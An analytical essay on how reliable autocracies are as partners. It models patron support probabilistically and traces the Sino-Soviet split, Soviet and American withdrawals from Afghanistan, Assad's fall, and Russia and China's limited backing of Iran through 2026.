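Treaty data also miss the informal cooperation between autocracies, and China still officially rejects alliances. Mokry therefore measures durability without using treaties or wars, by dividing the number of years in which two states had a given kind of contact by the number of years between the first contact and the last. If two leaders discuss security in five years out of ten, the score is 0.5. A high score shows only that officials keep meeting. By this approach, Russia was by far the deepest and most durable of China's partners among ten autocracies between 2019 and 2024, while cooperation on regime security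 and support in wartime extended to only a few countries.

### Needing every partner, or any one of them

Whether two thirds is a good rate depends on how many partners have to keep their word. Suppose a regime has five partners, and each keeps its word with probability 2/3, whatever the others do. The chance that all five do so is (2/3)⁵, or about 13%, while the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1/3)⁵, or about 99.6%. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of reliability.

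| Chance that each partner keeps faith | Basis | All five do | At least three do | At least one does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Leeds, 1816–1944 | 24% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 67% | Chiba and colleagues, two centuries | 13% | 79% | 99.6% |
| 41% | Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts | 1% | 33% | 93% |
| 14% | Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts after 1945 | Below 0.01% | 2% | 53% |

A network that needs every member to cooperate is fragile even if each one is fairly reliable. If five autocracies agree to refuse refuge to one another's exiles, for instance, a dissident needs only one of them to break the agreement. A network is robust when help from any one patron is enough. One permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution, and one large buyer of sanctioned oil may bring in enough money to pay the police. Even if each partner had only a 14% chance of helping, a regime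 with five possible rescuers would have a slightly better than even chance of finding one.

Few regimes have five possible rescuers, though. A rescuer must be strong enough as well as willing, and most members of any group of autocracies could not save another alone. If each capable patron has a 2/3 chance of helping, the chance that at least one helps is 67% with one patron and 89% with two. To become entrenched, a regime must also survive more than one crisis. A regime that needs rescue five times has a 13% chance of getting it every time with one patron, 55% with two, and 98% with five.

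These numbers are correct only if partners decide independently, which is unrealistic because a threat that frightens one patron will often frighten the rest. Suppose that in one crisis out of six, helping would mean war with a superpower and nobody helps, while in the other five each partner helps with probability 0.8. Each partner still helps two thirds of the time on average. The chance that all five help rises to 27%, because they now tend to act together, but the chance that nobody helps rises from 0.4% to nearly 17%. Adding patrons hardly reduces that 17%, since almost all of it comes from the crisis they all avoid. A ruler would do better with patrons who fear different enemies, but China and Russia, the two strongest candidates, both have good reason to avoid a war with the United States.

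## The Sino-Soviet split and the dispute over shared military technology

China and Russia have been formal allies against the United States before. In February 1950, China and the Soviet Union signed a thirty-year Treaty of Friendship, Alliance and Mutual Assistance. Communist parties ruled both countries, and over the next decade the Soviet Union gave China factories, missiles and much of the knowledge it needed to build an atomic bomb. One of their first serious quarrels was over who would own a radio station. In 1960 the Soviet Union called its experts home, and in 1969 the two armies fought on their common border. Many of the letters and minutes from these years are now public, so historians can follow the break closely.

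### Aid in return for support

HISTORY.com's *USSR and PRC sign mutual defense treaty* (2009) recounts that Stalin lent China $300 million and agreed to return a Manchurian railway and two ports that Soviet forces had taken at the end of the Second World War. He also obtained joint ownership of four companies on Chinese territory. After Stalin died in 1953, Nikita Khrushchev dissolved these companies and gave up the naval base at Port Arthur, and Mao credited him with restoring trust. The alliance looked solid to outsiders, and an early CIA estimate found no reliable sign that either government had taken an important step that concerned them both without the other's consent.

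Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, connect Soviet nuclear aid to China with Khrushchev's struggles at home. In October 1954, while Khrushchev was still competing with other Soviet leaders to succeed Stalin, Mao asked him for help with nuclear weapons. Khrushchev answered that Soviet weapons already protected China, but he offered a small research reactor. In June 1957 his rivals tried to remove him. Mao's party backed him, and on 15 October the Soviet Union signed an agreement to give China a teaching model of an atomic bomb with its blueprints, sell it uranium enrichment equipment, and help it produce missiles and design a test site.

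Shen and Xia believe that Khrushchev personally made this decision to repay Mao. They infer this largely from the timing, which fits well, but Moscow was also getting diplomatic help from China. According to the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*, China endorsed a Soviet proposal to suspend nuclear tests in December 1957, then opposed Soviet disarmament plans in 1960, after the aid had stopped. Either way, the bargain had the same weakness as a promise of rescue, because Mao gave his support at once and the bomb was due later, when Khrushchev might no longer need him.

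Soviet help was generous but had limits. The head of China's Institute of Physics recalled that the institute had about 60 nuclear physicists when a Soviet team arrived in May 1957, and 6,000 when the team's leader left two and a half years later. But the Soviet weapons experts who came to China could lecture only on a 1951 bomb design, and each could cover only the part he was responsible for. The R-2 missile that China received was an improved German V-2 that the Soviet army had already retired. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of China's advanced weapons, concluded that the Soviets wanted to stay well ahead. This would be expected of a supplier that fears its client will stop needing it. The Soviet promise of a sample bomb was therefore unusual, since the bomb would have helped China do without Soviet protection.

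Joint ownership had not always caused trouble. In 1956 eleven socialist countries founded a nuclear research institute at Dubna, near Moscow. The Soviet Union paid half of the costs and China a fifth, all members were entitled to the results, and Chinese physicists who worked there spoke warmly of it. In the same year, Moscow proposed changing an agreement on uranium mining in China. The Soviet Union withdrew its investment and left China in charge, but the Soviet experts stayed. So by 1958 the two governments had an arrangement that worked for projects on Chinese soil, in which China owned the project and Soviet experts advised.

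### The radio station

In April 1958 the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, proposed that the Soviet Union and China jointly build a powerful long-wave radio station on the Chinese coast to communicate with submarines in the Pacific. *The Secret Negotiations of N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, July-August 1958* (Pantsov and Pivovarov, 2024) shows that China had no objection to the station itself. Its own officers had raised the idea the previous November. The station would cost 110 million rubles. According to the Chinese defence minister, Peng Dehuai, the Soviet Union would pay 70 million of this and China 40 million.

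On 7 June, commenting on a report from Peng, Mao insisted that China pay for everything in cash, including any Soviet equipment, and said both countries could use the station once it was finished (*Remarks, Mao Zedong, Concerning the Soviet Request*, 1958). He added that China should let the matter drag on if the Soviets applied heavy pressure. Peng sent Malinovsky the counter-offer five days later.

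| Date in 1958 | Who proposed it | Who would pay | Who would own it | Who would use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 April | Malinovsky | Soviet Union about 70%, China about 30% | Both | Both |
| 12 June | Peng | China | China | Both |
| 11 July | Soviet draft agreement | Both | Both, under joint management | Both |
| 31 July | Khrushchev, in Beijing | China, with Soviet credit that it need not fully repay | China | Both |
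| 3 August | Agreement signed by Malinovsky and Peng | China | China | Both |

Mao told Khrushchev that the July draft would have made the station entirely Soviet property, but the editors of Mao's remarks describe the draft as a plan for joint construction and management.

Nobody disputed that both navies would use the station, but Mao offered to pay 70 million rubles more than Moscow had asked so that China alone would own it. This was a lot of money for a poor country. In May his premier, Zhou Enlai, had asked for Soviet help worth almost 400 million rubles with 48 industrial projects in 1959. When Khrushchev kept pressing him to accept credit, Mao replied that China would not build the station at all if the Soviets insisted on helping.

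Khrushchev admitted in his memoirs that he had not understood Mao's objections at the time. He had assumed that the armed forces of the socialist countries served one purpose, so it hardly mattered which country owned what. He later decided that Mao must have felt the Soviets were worming their way into China. The shared ideology probably made the dispute worse, because it kept Moscow from seeing why an ally would object.

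### The submarine fleet

On 28 June Zhou asked for Soviet help in building a navy, including submarines. The Soviet ambassador, Pavel Yudin, brought the answer to Mao on the evening of 21 July. By Pantsov and Pivovarov's account, Yudin said the Soviet Union proposed a joint fleet, split equally and based in ports along the Chinese coast, instead of helping China build its own. The Soviet navy had reason to want this, because narrow straits shut in its Baltic and Black Sea fleets and islands hemmed in its Pacific port at Vladivostok. Mao asked who would be in charge of the joint fleet, and Yudin could not tell him.

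Mao slept badly and summoned Yudin again the next morning. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Minutes of Conversation, Mao Zedong and Ambassador Yudin* (1958) records his side of the five-hour meeting. "You never trust the Chinese! You only trust the Russians!" he told the ambassador. He asked sarcastically why, if Moscow wanted joint ownership, it should not include the army, industry, agriculture and schools as well. He went back over Stalin's four joint companies and Stalin's doubts about the Chinese revolution. He said Khrushchev had earned credibility by abolishing the companies, but the question of ownership now reminded him of Stalin again.

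Yet Mao offered the Soviet navy the use of all China's ports and bases in a war, provided that Chinese forces could operate from Soviet ones such as Vladivostok. Each country would command the forces fighting on its own territory, and the two governments could sign an agreement on this in advance. In peacetime he would accept only advisers and help with construction. He was promising support in a crisis, a kind of promise that is usually hard to believe, while refusing to share a system from day to day. This promise left China in control of its coast until a war came, whereas the joint fleet would have put Soviet crews and officers in Chinese harbours permanently.

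Mao also suspected that Moscow was using China's need for submarines to obtain bases. He told Yudin that he would rather refuse such aid for ten thousand years than accept even one small political condition. When he repeated the complaint to Khrushchev nine days later, Khrushchev asked whether Yudin had really said that there would be no help without a joint fleet. Mao admitted that Yudin had not said this, but said it was the essence of what he had understood. A weaker partner that expects such pressure may react before the stronger one makes any threat.

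### Khrushchev's denial

Khrushchev flew to Beijing on 31 July. In the Soviet record, *First Conversation between N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong* (1958), he said that his government had never intended to create a joint fleet. He said he had only wanted to discuss what kind of navy China should build, and that Yudin, who knew nothing about navies, had garbled the message. He also argued that "the fleet cannot be owned by two countries" because nobody can fight a war with two commanders. Mao agreed, and they wrote down that the question did not exist.

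Khrushchev's account is hard to assess. Pantsov and Pivovarov found that the letter Soviet leaders drafted in mid-July proposed only high-level talks about building up the Chinese navy, which supports him. But no record has surfaced of what he told Yudin in person, and several people at the meetings with Yudin heard the ambassador speak of a joint fleet. Khrushchev also told Mao that he had not seen Malinovsky's letter about the radio station, which Pantsov and Pivovarov call a lie. In his memoirs, he recalled that Soviet leaders had been thinking of a submarine base on Chinese territory, in exchange for a Chinese base in the Soviet north. Yudin may well have exaggerated the plan, but Mao was right that Moscow was interested in the Chinese coast.

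Within days China had won both arguments. Malinovsky and Peng signed the radio station agreement on Chinese terms on 3 August. Despite the dispute over ownership, the Soviet Union kept supplying things that China could own outright. On 8 August it agreed to help build or expand 47 industrial plants, according to *Soviet-Chinese Relations, 1945–1970*. In February 1959 it agreed to sell China five types of naval vessel and two types of missile, with the right to manufacture them, though it refused to help with nuclear-powered submarines.

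But it did lasting damage to the two leaders' regard for each other. Mao received Khrushchev for their second talk at a swimming pool, wearing a dressing gown, and afterwards told one of his entourage that he had stuck a needle into Khrushchev. Khrushchev went home offended, especially by the complaints about Soviet experts whom China had asked for. At the end of October he insisted on reducing trade with China somewhat, and by the end of the year he had cut the number of Soviet specialists there from 2,419 to 1,285.

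### The Taiwan Strait and the withheld bomb

On 23 August, three weeks after Khrushchev left, Chinese artillery began shelling Jinmen, an island held by the rival Chinese government in Taiwan. China had not consulted Moscow, which now risked being drawn into a war with the United States. Shen and Xia think this finally persuaded Khrushchev that Mao was too belligerent to be trusted with nuclear weapons.

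On 7 September 1958 Zhou told the Soviet foreign minister that if the United States attacked China with tactical nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would only have to issue a stern warning. This offer would have released the Soviet Union from part of its promise to China. Khrushchev (1958) told his colleagues that Zhou was probably testing their reaction. The Soviet leaders declined the offer on 27 September, writing that they were ready to help if China came under attack (*Letter, Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union*, Digital Archive, 1958).

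On 16 September Khrushchev had also urged China, through its ambassador, to shell the islands harder, and had offered bombers armed with missiles. The aircraft would remain Soviet property with Soviet crews, under Chinese command. These actions suggest he was willing to get involved in the crisis, although he may have thought by then that the danger was passing. The offer was also another proposal to put Soviet-owned weapons on Chinese soil, six weeks after he had told Mao that no one intended to do so.

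In a smaller dispute that autumn, the Soviet Union was the one asking for technology. An American Sidewinder, a heat-seeking air-to-air missile, had landed in China without exploding, and the Soviets asked to examine it. The Chinese first did not answer, then said they were studying it themselves, and months later handed it over without its heat sensor. Khrushchev, whose memoirs are a main source for the story, suspected that the Chinese had kept the sensor. He retaliated by withholding material on a newer Soviet missile.

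The sample bomb was ready to ship. Moscow first asked China to build a special storeroom for it, then objected to the storeroom's security. By one Russian account, guards watched over the bomb in sealed railway cars for about half a year, but the order to send it never came. On 20 June 1959, the Soviet leaders told China in the *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959) that they would not send it for now.

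Soviet leaders said they were withholding the bomb designs because of the negotiations in Geneva, where the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were discussing a ban on nuclear tests. They argued that Western governments might wreck the talks if they learned that Moscow was giving China a bomb. They also said that China would need at least two years to produce the material for a weapon and had no use for the designs until then. Soviet experts would continue helping China build a nuclear industry, they said, and the two parties could decide later how to proceed. They added that if war broke out, Soviet nuclear weapons would protect every country in the socialist camp.

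The talks were real, and the delay may have been meant partly as a warning, as Shen and Xia suggest. But the Soviet leaders also wrote that if they signed a test ban, a Chinese test would give the West grounds to abandon it. China could hardly expect them to support its bomb more once the treaty was in force. Instead of a weapon that China could have learned to copy, they were offering a promise that they could break. Mao had decided years earlier not to depend on that promise, and his government now named the bomb project 596, after the year and month of the letter.

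### The recall of the specialists and the border war

On 18 July 1960 the Soviet embassy told China that all Soviet experts, including military ones, would leave. In the Digital Archive's *Note, the Soviet Embassy in Beijing to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1960), the embassy complained that Chinese officials had pressed anti-Soviet pamphlets on the experts, ignored their advice and in some cases burned their recommendations. It said some experts had reported being spied on. It added that Moscow had offered to withdraw them in 1956–57 and again in 1958, and that China had asked for them to stay.

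The two governments roughly agreed on how many specialists left. On the day of the note, Khrushchev told the East German leadership that there were about 1,500 in China (*Letter, Khrushchev to the Central Committee of The Socialist Unity Party*, 1960). In 1963 the *People's Daily*, the Chinese party's newspaper, put the number who left at 1,390 and accused Moscow of tearing up 343 contracts and cancelling 257 scientific and technical projects.

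China's nuclear programme suffered badly. Of the 30 nuclear projects for which the Soviet Union had promised help, only nine were complete by September 1960, and another nine shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. Departing experts took important blueprints home, but some left documents behind, and their Chinese colleagues kept the training they had received. China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, within the eight years that Zhou had allowed in 1959. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called withholding the model bomb a blunder, because it came too late to stop the programme and left Moscow without leverage.

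In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over Zhenbao, a small island in the Ussuri River, and dozens of soldiers died. That summer a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear facilities, some of which Soviet engineers had helped to build. The two countries' 1950 alliance treaty remained formally in force until 1980, so how long it lasted is a poor measure of the alliance's success.

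### Why the alliance broke

Lorenz Lüthi argues in *The Sino-Soviet Split* (2008) that ideology was the main cause of the split. The two parties disagreed over how to build a socialist economy, how to judge Stalin and whether communist countries could live in peace with the capitalist West, and Mao's growing radicalism made these differences harder to resolve. This explanation fits the events of 1960, when the Soviet embassy complained at length about doctrinal pamphlets, better than those of 1958. Even at his angriest that year, Mao told Yudin that the two countries agreed on nine points out of ten, and he and Khrushchev spent much of their time in Beijing discussing their common enemies quite amicably.

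Sergey Radchenko, in *Two Suns in the Heavens* (2009), gives more weight to the struggle for leadership between unequal allies. The Soviet leaders expected to be in charge, and Mao would not accept a junior place. This explains why he turned down money for the radio station and complained to Yudin that Moscow treated other parties as a father treats his sons. Radchenko's account also fits Walt's argument that a movement with a single centre tends to divide its followers, but it does less to explain why Khrushchev promised a bomb to a rival for the leadership in 1957 and withheld it two years later.

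Shen and Xia's account of that decision is the most convincing, though fear of entrapment was probably only part of the reason. On 29 September 1958, during the Taiwan crisis, Moscow signed a further agreement setting out its aid to China's nuclear industry in more detail. If fear of a reckless ally with nuclear weapons had been Khrushchev's only motive, he would have had good reason to stop the aid then. Shen and Xia also stress that he needed Mao's support in 1957 but not in 1959, when he was secure at home. By then he had less to gain from keeping the promise, and the test-ban talks gave him a further reason to break it.

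The three explanations are largely compatible because they fit different decisions. Mao's concern for status and sovereignty best explains his refusal in 1958, and Khrushchev's changed interests best explain the withheld bomb. Ideology then turned private grievances into public positions that neither party could easily abandon. Personal dislike made the quarrel worse, but it cannot be the main cause. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him on 14 October 1964, two days before China's nuclear test. His successors could have blamed him for the quarrel and made peace, yet the worst fighting came under them. The encyclopedia entry *Sino-Soviet split* dates the end of the rivalry to 1989.

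This history does not fit easily with the finding that party-run autocracies cooperate better than personalist ones. Both countries had strong ruling parties, and Zhou told Yudin that the whole Chinese Politburo agreed with Mao. But Mao and Khrushchev made the most important decisions largely by themselves, so their parties may have restrained them less than one would expect in a party-run autocracy.

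### Two regimes that survived the split

A dispute over who would control shared military equipment badly damaged the Sino-Soviet alliance, even though the two countries had a common enemy, a common ideology and a treaty. It convinced Mao that Soviet help came with Soviet control and Khrushchev that China was ungrateful, and these beliefs shaped how each interpreted the other's later conduct. The dispute did not end the alliance by itself, since large aid agreements followed it. Two governments with less in common would presumably find it even harder to share such equipment.

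The split did far less harm to the two regimes than to the alliance. The Soviet Union recalled its experts during the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt at rapid industrialisation. China's rulers lost their main patron at one of their weakest moments, four years before they had a nuclear bomb, yet they kept power. The Chinese Communist Party still rules today, and the Soviet party lasted until 1991. Because of the quarrel, both countries kept large armies on a border that allies would hardly have needed to guard. But neither regime had needed the other to control its own population. The Sino-Soviet case is strong evidence that autocracies do not need to trust one another to stay in power, at least in large states that can run their own police and armies.

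Smaller communist states depended on patrons, and some of them gained from the split. In July 1961 North Korea signed defence treaties with the Soviet Union and China within a week of each other. Its ruling family, which handled the rivalry with particular skill, is still in power. North Vietnam took weapons from both countries during its war with the United States. When Moscow cut off Albania in 1961, China gave it aid, and the Albanian regime survived for more than a decade after China ended that aid in 1978. Because the two patrons were rivals, each had to worry that a client would go over to the other side, and so had a reason to keep supporting it. Friendly patrons could have agreed on what to demand from a client, or agreed to abandon it.

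## When patrons abandon the regimes they support

Albania's communist regime survived for years after losing two patrons, while Mohammad Najibullah's government in Afghanistan fell less than four months after losing one. Some patrons have abandoned clients whose armies had already collapsed, some have abandoned clients that were still fighting, and others have stayed when they could easily have left.

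### The patron's decision

A patron has reason to keep helping as long as

(rise in the client's chance of survival × value of the client) + reputation lost by leaving > cost of helping

Suppose the client's survival is worth 100 to the patron, leaving would damage the patron's reputation by 10, and another year of help costs 30. While the client's army is fighting, the help raises the client's chance of surviving the year from 40% to 80%. That increase is worth 40 to the patron, and staying also avoids the reputational damage of 10, so the patron gains 50 at a cost of 30. If the army stops fighting, the same help raises the chance of survival by only 10 percentage points. The benefit of staying falls to 20 and the patron leaves, even though the client's value and the cost of help have not changed. With these numbers, the patron switches from full support to none once it estimates the increase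 at less than 20 percentage points, so support can end very suddenly.

Changes in the other terms can reverse either decision:

| Situation | Rise in chance of survival | Value | Reputation | Cost | Gain from staying | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The client's army fights | 0.4 | 100 | 10 | 30 | 50 | Stay |
| The army stops fighting | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 30 | 20 | Leave |
| The army fights, but the patron cares less about the client | 0.4 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 26 | Leave |
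| The army stops fighting, but the patron publicly promised to defend the client | 0.1 | 100 | 30 | 30 | 40 | Stay |
| The army stops fighting, but help is cheap | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 5 | 20 | Stay |

The client's value here is what the patron would lose if the regime fell, which depends on who would take over. Gabuev and Umarov (2026) argue in *Why Are China and Russia Not Rushing to Help Iran?* that any successor to the Iranian regime would have to deal with China, the main buyer of Iran's oil. China could therefore value Iran highly but care much less about who rules it.

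Few of the client's soldiers want to die for a government that is about to lose, so many will fight only if they expect the patron to stay. If everyone expects the patron to stay, the soldiers fight, staying is worth 50 to the patron, and it stays. If everyone expects it to leave, the soldiers go home, staying is worth only 20, and it leaves. Either outcome can happen with the same client and the same costs, so distrust alone may bring down a regime that its patron could have saved.

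Nobody can measure these quantities, so it is easy to pick values afterwards that fit whatever the patron did. The rule is more informative when independent evidence shows which term changed first.

### Eastern Europe in 1989

The Warsaw Treaty of 1955 obliged the Soviet Union and its East European allies to help one another against an armed attack in Europe, but not to protect communist governments from their own citizens. East European rulers still had good reason to expect the Soviet Union to rescue them. Soviet troops crushed a revolution in Hungary in 1956 and ended a reform movement in Czechoslovakia in 1968, and Leonid Brezhnev then claimed a right to intervene wherever socialism was in danger.

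The Soviet leaders had privately begun to doubt this policy by December 1981, when the independent trade union Solidarity was threatening communist rule in Poland. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his colleagues that they could not risk sending troops even if Solidarity took power, partly because Western sanctions would be a heavy burden. The Polish government imposed martial law with its own forces and survived for the time being. Because these discussions were secret, other governments in the region could keep believing in the old promise.

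Mikhail Gorbachev made the change public in December 1988, when he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. He wanted arms agreements and credit from the West, and an invasion would have lost him both. Solidarity won Poland's partly free elections in June 1989 and led a new government by September, and the Soviet Union did not intervene. That autumn more than 300,000 Soviet soldiers in East Germany stayed in their barracks while the regime collapsed. By the end of the year communist rule had ended or was ending in all six of Moscow's remaining Warsaw Pact allies.

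The evidence here suggests that Moscow withdrew its support because providing it had become a greater burden, since Soviet troops could almost certainly have kept some of these parties in office for a while. Gorbachev may not have thought he was giving the regimes up. He seems to have hoped that reforming communists would win popular support, and if so, he would have expected them to survive without Soviet tanks.

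The six communist regimes that fell in Eastern Europe in 1989 had all relied, to different degrees, on the Soviet Union. Romania's ruler, Nicolae Ceaușescu, had kept his distance from Moscow and hosted no Soviet troops, but he too fell after Romanians saw neighbouring regimes collapse. When one patron supports a group of regimes, a change in its policy can bring down most of them within months.

### Two withdrawals from Afghanistan

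The Soviet Union signed a treaty with Afghanistan's communist government in 1978 that committed the two countries to consult and take appropriate measures for their security. It sent its army into Afghanistan the next year and withdrew the last soldiers in February 1989. President Najibullah's army defeated a rebel assault on the city of Jalalabad that spring, though many Western officials had expected him to fall within months of the withdrawal. The Soviet Union was still sending his government weapons, fuel, food and money worth, by common estimates, about $3 billion a year.

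Najibullah lost his support in Moscow before his army collapsed. In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials, including the head of the KGB and the defence minister, tried to overthrow Gorbachev and failed. These men had been among Najibullah's strongest backers. In September the new Soviet foreign minister agreed with the United States that both countries would stop arming the Afghan sides on 1 January 1992. The Soviet Union dissolved a few days before then, and Boris Yeltsin's Russian government had no interest in paying for the war.

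Najibullah had kept powerful militias loyal with Soviet money and supplies. Early in 1992 one of the strongest, under Abdul Rashid Dostum, changed sides. Najibullah announced in March that he would step down, failed to escape in April, and took refuge in a United Nations compound as rebel forces closed in on Kabul. The Taliban killed him in 1996.

Soviet help was still making a large difference to Najibullah's survival when it ended, but the people who ran Moscow had come to value him less. Under the rule, with a rise of 0.4, a cost of 30 and a reputation of 10, a patron leaves once it values the client at less than 50. Najibullah could have done little about this, because the decline came from the change of leaders in Moscow and not from his own performance.

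The United States later left an Afghan government in a similar position. In February 2020 the Trump administration agreed with the Taliban to withdraw American forces, and in April 2021 President Joe Biden confirmed the withdrawal. The foreign contractors who maintained the Afghan air force also left. Afghan units began surrendering, often after local bargains with the Taliban, and Kabul fell on 15 August, two weeks before the last American soldiers flew out. On 16 August Biden said that Americans should not fight a war that Afghan forces would not fight for themselves. But many of those forces had stopped fighting after they learned that the Americans were leaving. Soviet supplies had kept Najibullah's government in power for three years after the Soviet army left.

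Half a century earlier, the United States had broken a more explicit promise. In January 1973 President Richard Nixon wrote privately to South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, that America would respond with full force if North Vietnam violated the coming peace agreement. Congress, which had not seen the letter, banned American combat in Indochina from that August and then cut aid. Saigon fell in April 1975. A legislature can refuse to fund a promise that an elected president wants to keep, which fits Gartzke and Gleditsch's argument that informal promises from democracies are weak.

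### Assad's last two weeks

Russia had no public treaty that obliged it to defend Bashar al-Assad from Syrian rebels. But it had fought for him since September 2015 and held long leases on a naval base at Tartus and an air base at Hmeimim. Iran had sent officers and militias, and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group it supports, had supplied some of Assad's most effective ground troops.

By late 2024 Russia needed its aircraft and soldiers in Ukraine, and Israel had badly damaged Hezbollah. Rebels attacked on 27 November and took Aleppo, Syria's second city, within days. Russia bombed them but sent no large reinforcements, and Iran withdrew its people. On 8 December the rebels entered Damascus. Russia offered Assad and his family only asylum, as Persuasion's *The Real Lesson of the Iran-Israel War* recounts.

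Putin told journalists later that month that 350 fighters had entered Aleppo while some 30,000 government and pro-Iranian troops retreated without fighting. He had an obvious motive for blaming the client, and the figures may be exaggerated, but the speed of the advance supports his main point. Air strikes can help an army that holds its ground, as they did in 2015, but they cannot replace one that has stopped fighting. Of all these cases, Assad's comes closest to the fall from 0.4 to 0.1.

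The Syrian army's collapse may not have been the only reason Russia didn't save the regime, because the fighting in Ukraine had also made it harder for Russia to help. Syrian soldiers may also have given up partly because they could see that Russia and Hezbollah were busy elsewhere.

Assad's two patrons had both fought for him, but they did not decide independently whether to keep doing so. Other wars had weakened both, and both saw his army dissolving, so they abandoned him at the same time.

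Russia probably lost less from Assad's fall than it had feared. Syria's new leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, visited Putin in Moscow in October 2025, and the two governments discussed the future of Russia's bases in Syria. A patron has less reason to defend a regime against rebels if it can work with them once they take power.

### What the Russia–Iran treaty requires

Persuasion's essay concludes from Syria and from Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 that authoritarian states desert one another when things get difficult. Whether Russia deserted Iran depends partly on what it had promised.

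Putin and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a strategic partnership treaty on 17 January 2025. Under Article 3, if either country is attacked, the other must not give the aggressor military or other assistance that would help it continue the attack, and must help to ensure a settlement under the UN Charter (text from Iran Watch, *Treaty on the Comprehensive Strategic Partnership*, 2025). Other articles provide for joint exercises, exchanges between the intelligence services and consultation about common military threats.

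Article 3 does not oblige Russia to fight for Iran, or even to arm it during a war. Russia could comply by refusing to help the attackers and calling for talks. Before parliament ratified the treaty, Russian deputy foreign minister Andrei Rudenko told lawmakers that it did not create a military alliance or a duty of mutual military assistance, according to TASS's *Partnership treaty with Iran does not mean military alliance*. The treaty was also not in force in June 2025. Iran's foreign ministry announced the start of its implementation on 2 October, Iran Daily reported.

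Russia made a stronger promise to North Korea than to Iran, in a treaty that came into force in December 2024, according to MEMRI, an American institute that monitors foreign media. *Considerations and key points in the Iran-Russia Comprehensive Strategic Partnership Agreement*, an article in an Iranian journal, notes that the Iran treaty also lacks the military assistance clause found in Russia's agreements with countries like Belarus. It adds that Russia has supported the United Arab Emirates' position on three islands that Iran controls, so the partners disagree even about Iranian territory.

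Both governments could gain from a weak treaty. OSW (2025), a research centre in Warsaw, judged at the time that Iran hoped closer military ties would make an American or Israeli attack less likely, and that Russia was displaying the partnership to win concessions over Ukraine from Donald Trump's incoming administration. The partnership gave Iran little protection, because Russia could offer to limit it in return for something better.

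Russia therefore broke no promise in June 2025, though it did abandon Iran in the broader sense of withholding support. According to Persuasion, Putin ignored a request for new air defences and presented himself as a mediator. China did not protect Iran either. The New Arab's *Why China and Russia are keeping out of the Iran war* (2026) says Iran fought largely alone, to the bitter disappointment of many Iranians, who had evidently expected more than the treaty promised.

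### Iran since February 2026

Russia, China and Iran signed a three-way pact a few weeks before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The pact promised deeper economic and defence ties but, according to Al Majalla's *China and Russia's calculated backing of Iran*, contained no security guarantees. The attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Russia and China condemned it and asked for an urgent meeting of the UN Security Council, but neither sent forces.

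On 11 March the Council voted to condemn Iran's own strikes on the Gulf monarchies and Jordan. Russia and China could have vetoed the resolution without risking any soldiers, but both abstained. A veto would have angered governments that China in particular has good reason to please. Gabuev and Umarov note that Saudi Arabia sells China more oil than Iran does, and that China's trade with the Emirates is almost ten times its trade with Iran. Iran, in turn, depends on China to buy its oil. Al Jazeera's *Where are Iran's allies?* (2026) cites an estimate that 87.2% of Iran's crude exports go to China.

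Gabuev and Umarov give other reasons for the two patrons' caution. Russia needed its modern air defences and missiles in Ukraine and was still negotiating with Washington. China was preparing for a visit by Trump and wanted to avoid a trade war. They also argue that the United States would badly damage its reputation if it withdrew its guarantees to its allies, whereas China has never given any. In fact China has had a defence treaty with North Korea since 1961, but it has given Iran no such guarantee. Because China promises so little, it risks little damage to its reputation by staying out. Feigenbaum (2026), in *Beijing Doesn’t Think Like Washington*, goes further, arguing that it is a mistake to read alliance obligations into Chinese policy at all.

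The early judgement that neither patron was giving tangible help was soon out of date. Russia sent drones, and by August Tabatabai and Drennan (2026), in *How America's Adversaries Have Stopped Fighting Alone*, could list reports that Russian intelligence had supplied targets for Iranian attacks. They also cite American intelligence officials who said Iran's Revolutionary Guards had planned strikes using AI-labelled images of American bases that a Chinese satellite company had published. In June, Western intelligence agencies assessed that Russian deliveries had helped restore Iran's missile stock to about three quarters of its pre-war size.

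A patron can apply the cost rule to each kind of help separately. If joining the war would cost Russia 300 on the scale used above, Russia should stay out even if its army could raise Iran's chance of survival from zero to 100 percent, because that change would be worth only 110. If satellite data costs 5, Russia should send it even if it has no reputation at stake and the data raises Iran's chance of survival by only 6 percentage points. High oil prices lowered the net cost further, because Russia's revenue from its main oil tax roughly doubled between March and April.

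Russia and China also benefited from staying out of the fighting. Holland and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump thanks China's Xi, Russia's Putin for being 'neutral' in Iran war*, report that Trump thanked both leaders in June, after a ceasefire agreement, for having made things "a lot better". In April, he had threatened China with 50% tariffs after a report that it was preparing to send Iran weapons. The United States could reward Russia and China for restraint and punish them for supporting Iran, and Iran could offer them little to compete with that.

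The June agreement did not settle the conflict. In early November the United States was still blockading Iranian ports, and mediators had just finished another round of talks without a breakthrough. Iranian sources thought a new American attack more likely than a deal, according to AsiaOne's *Iran says contacts over ending war continue after talks finish* (2026). Iran turned further towards Russia. Chatham House's *The war is pushing Iran closer to Russia* (2026) interprets a series of meetings as a sign that Tehran sees Moscow as key to its short-term survival. Eight months into the war, Iran was still seeking the kind of air defences it had needed in 2025. The new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, sent his security chief to Moscow with a personal letter asking Putin for S-400 systems, according to a *Telegraph* report cited in Iran International's *Khamenei sent security chief to Moscow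 to seek S-400 air defenses* (2026).

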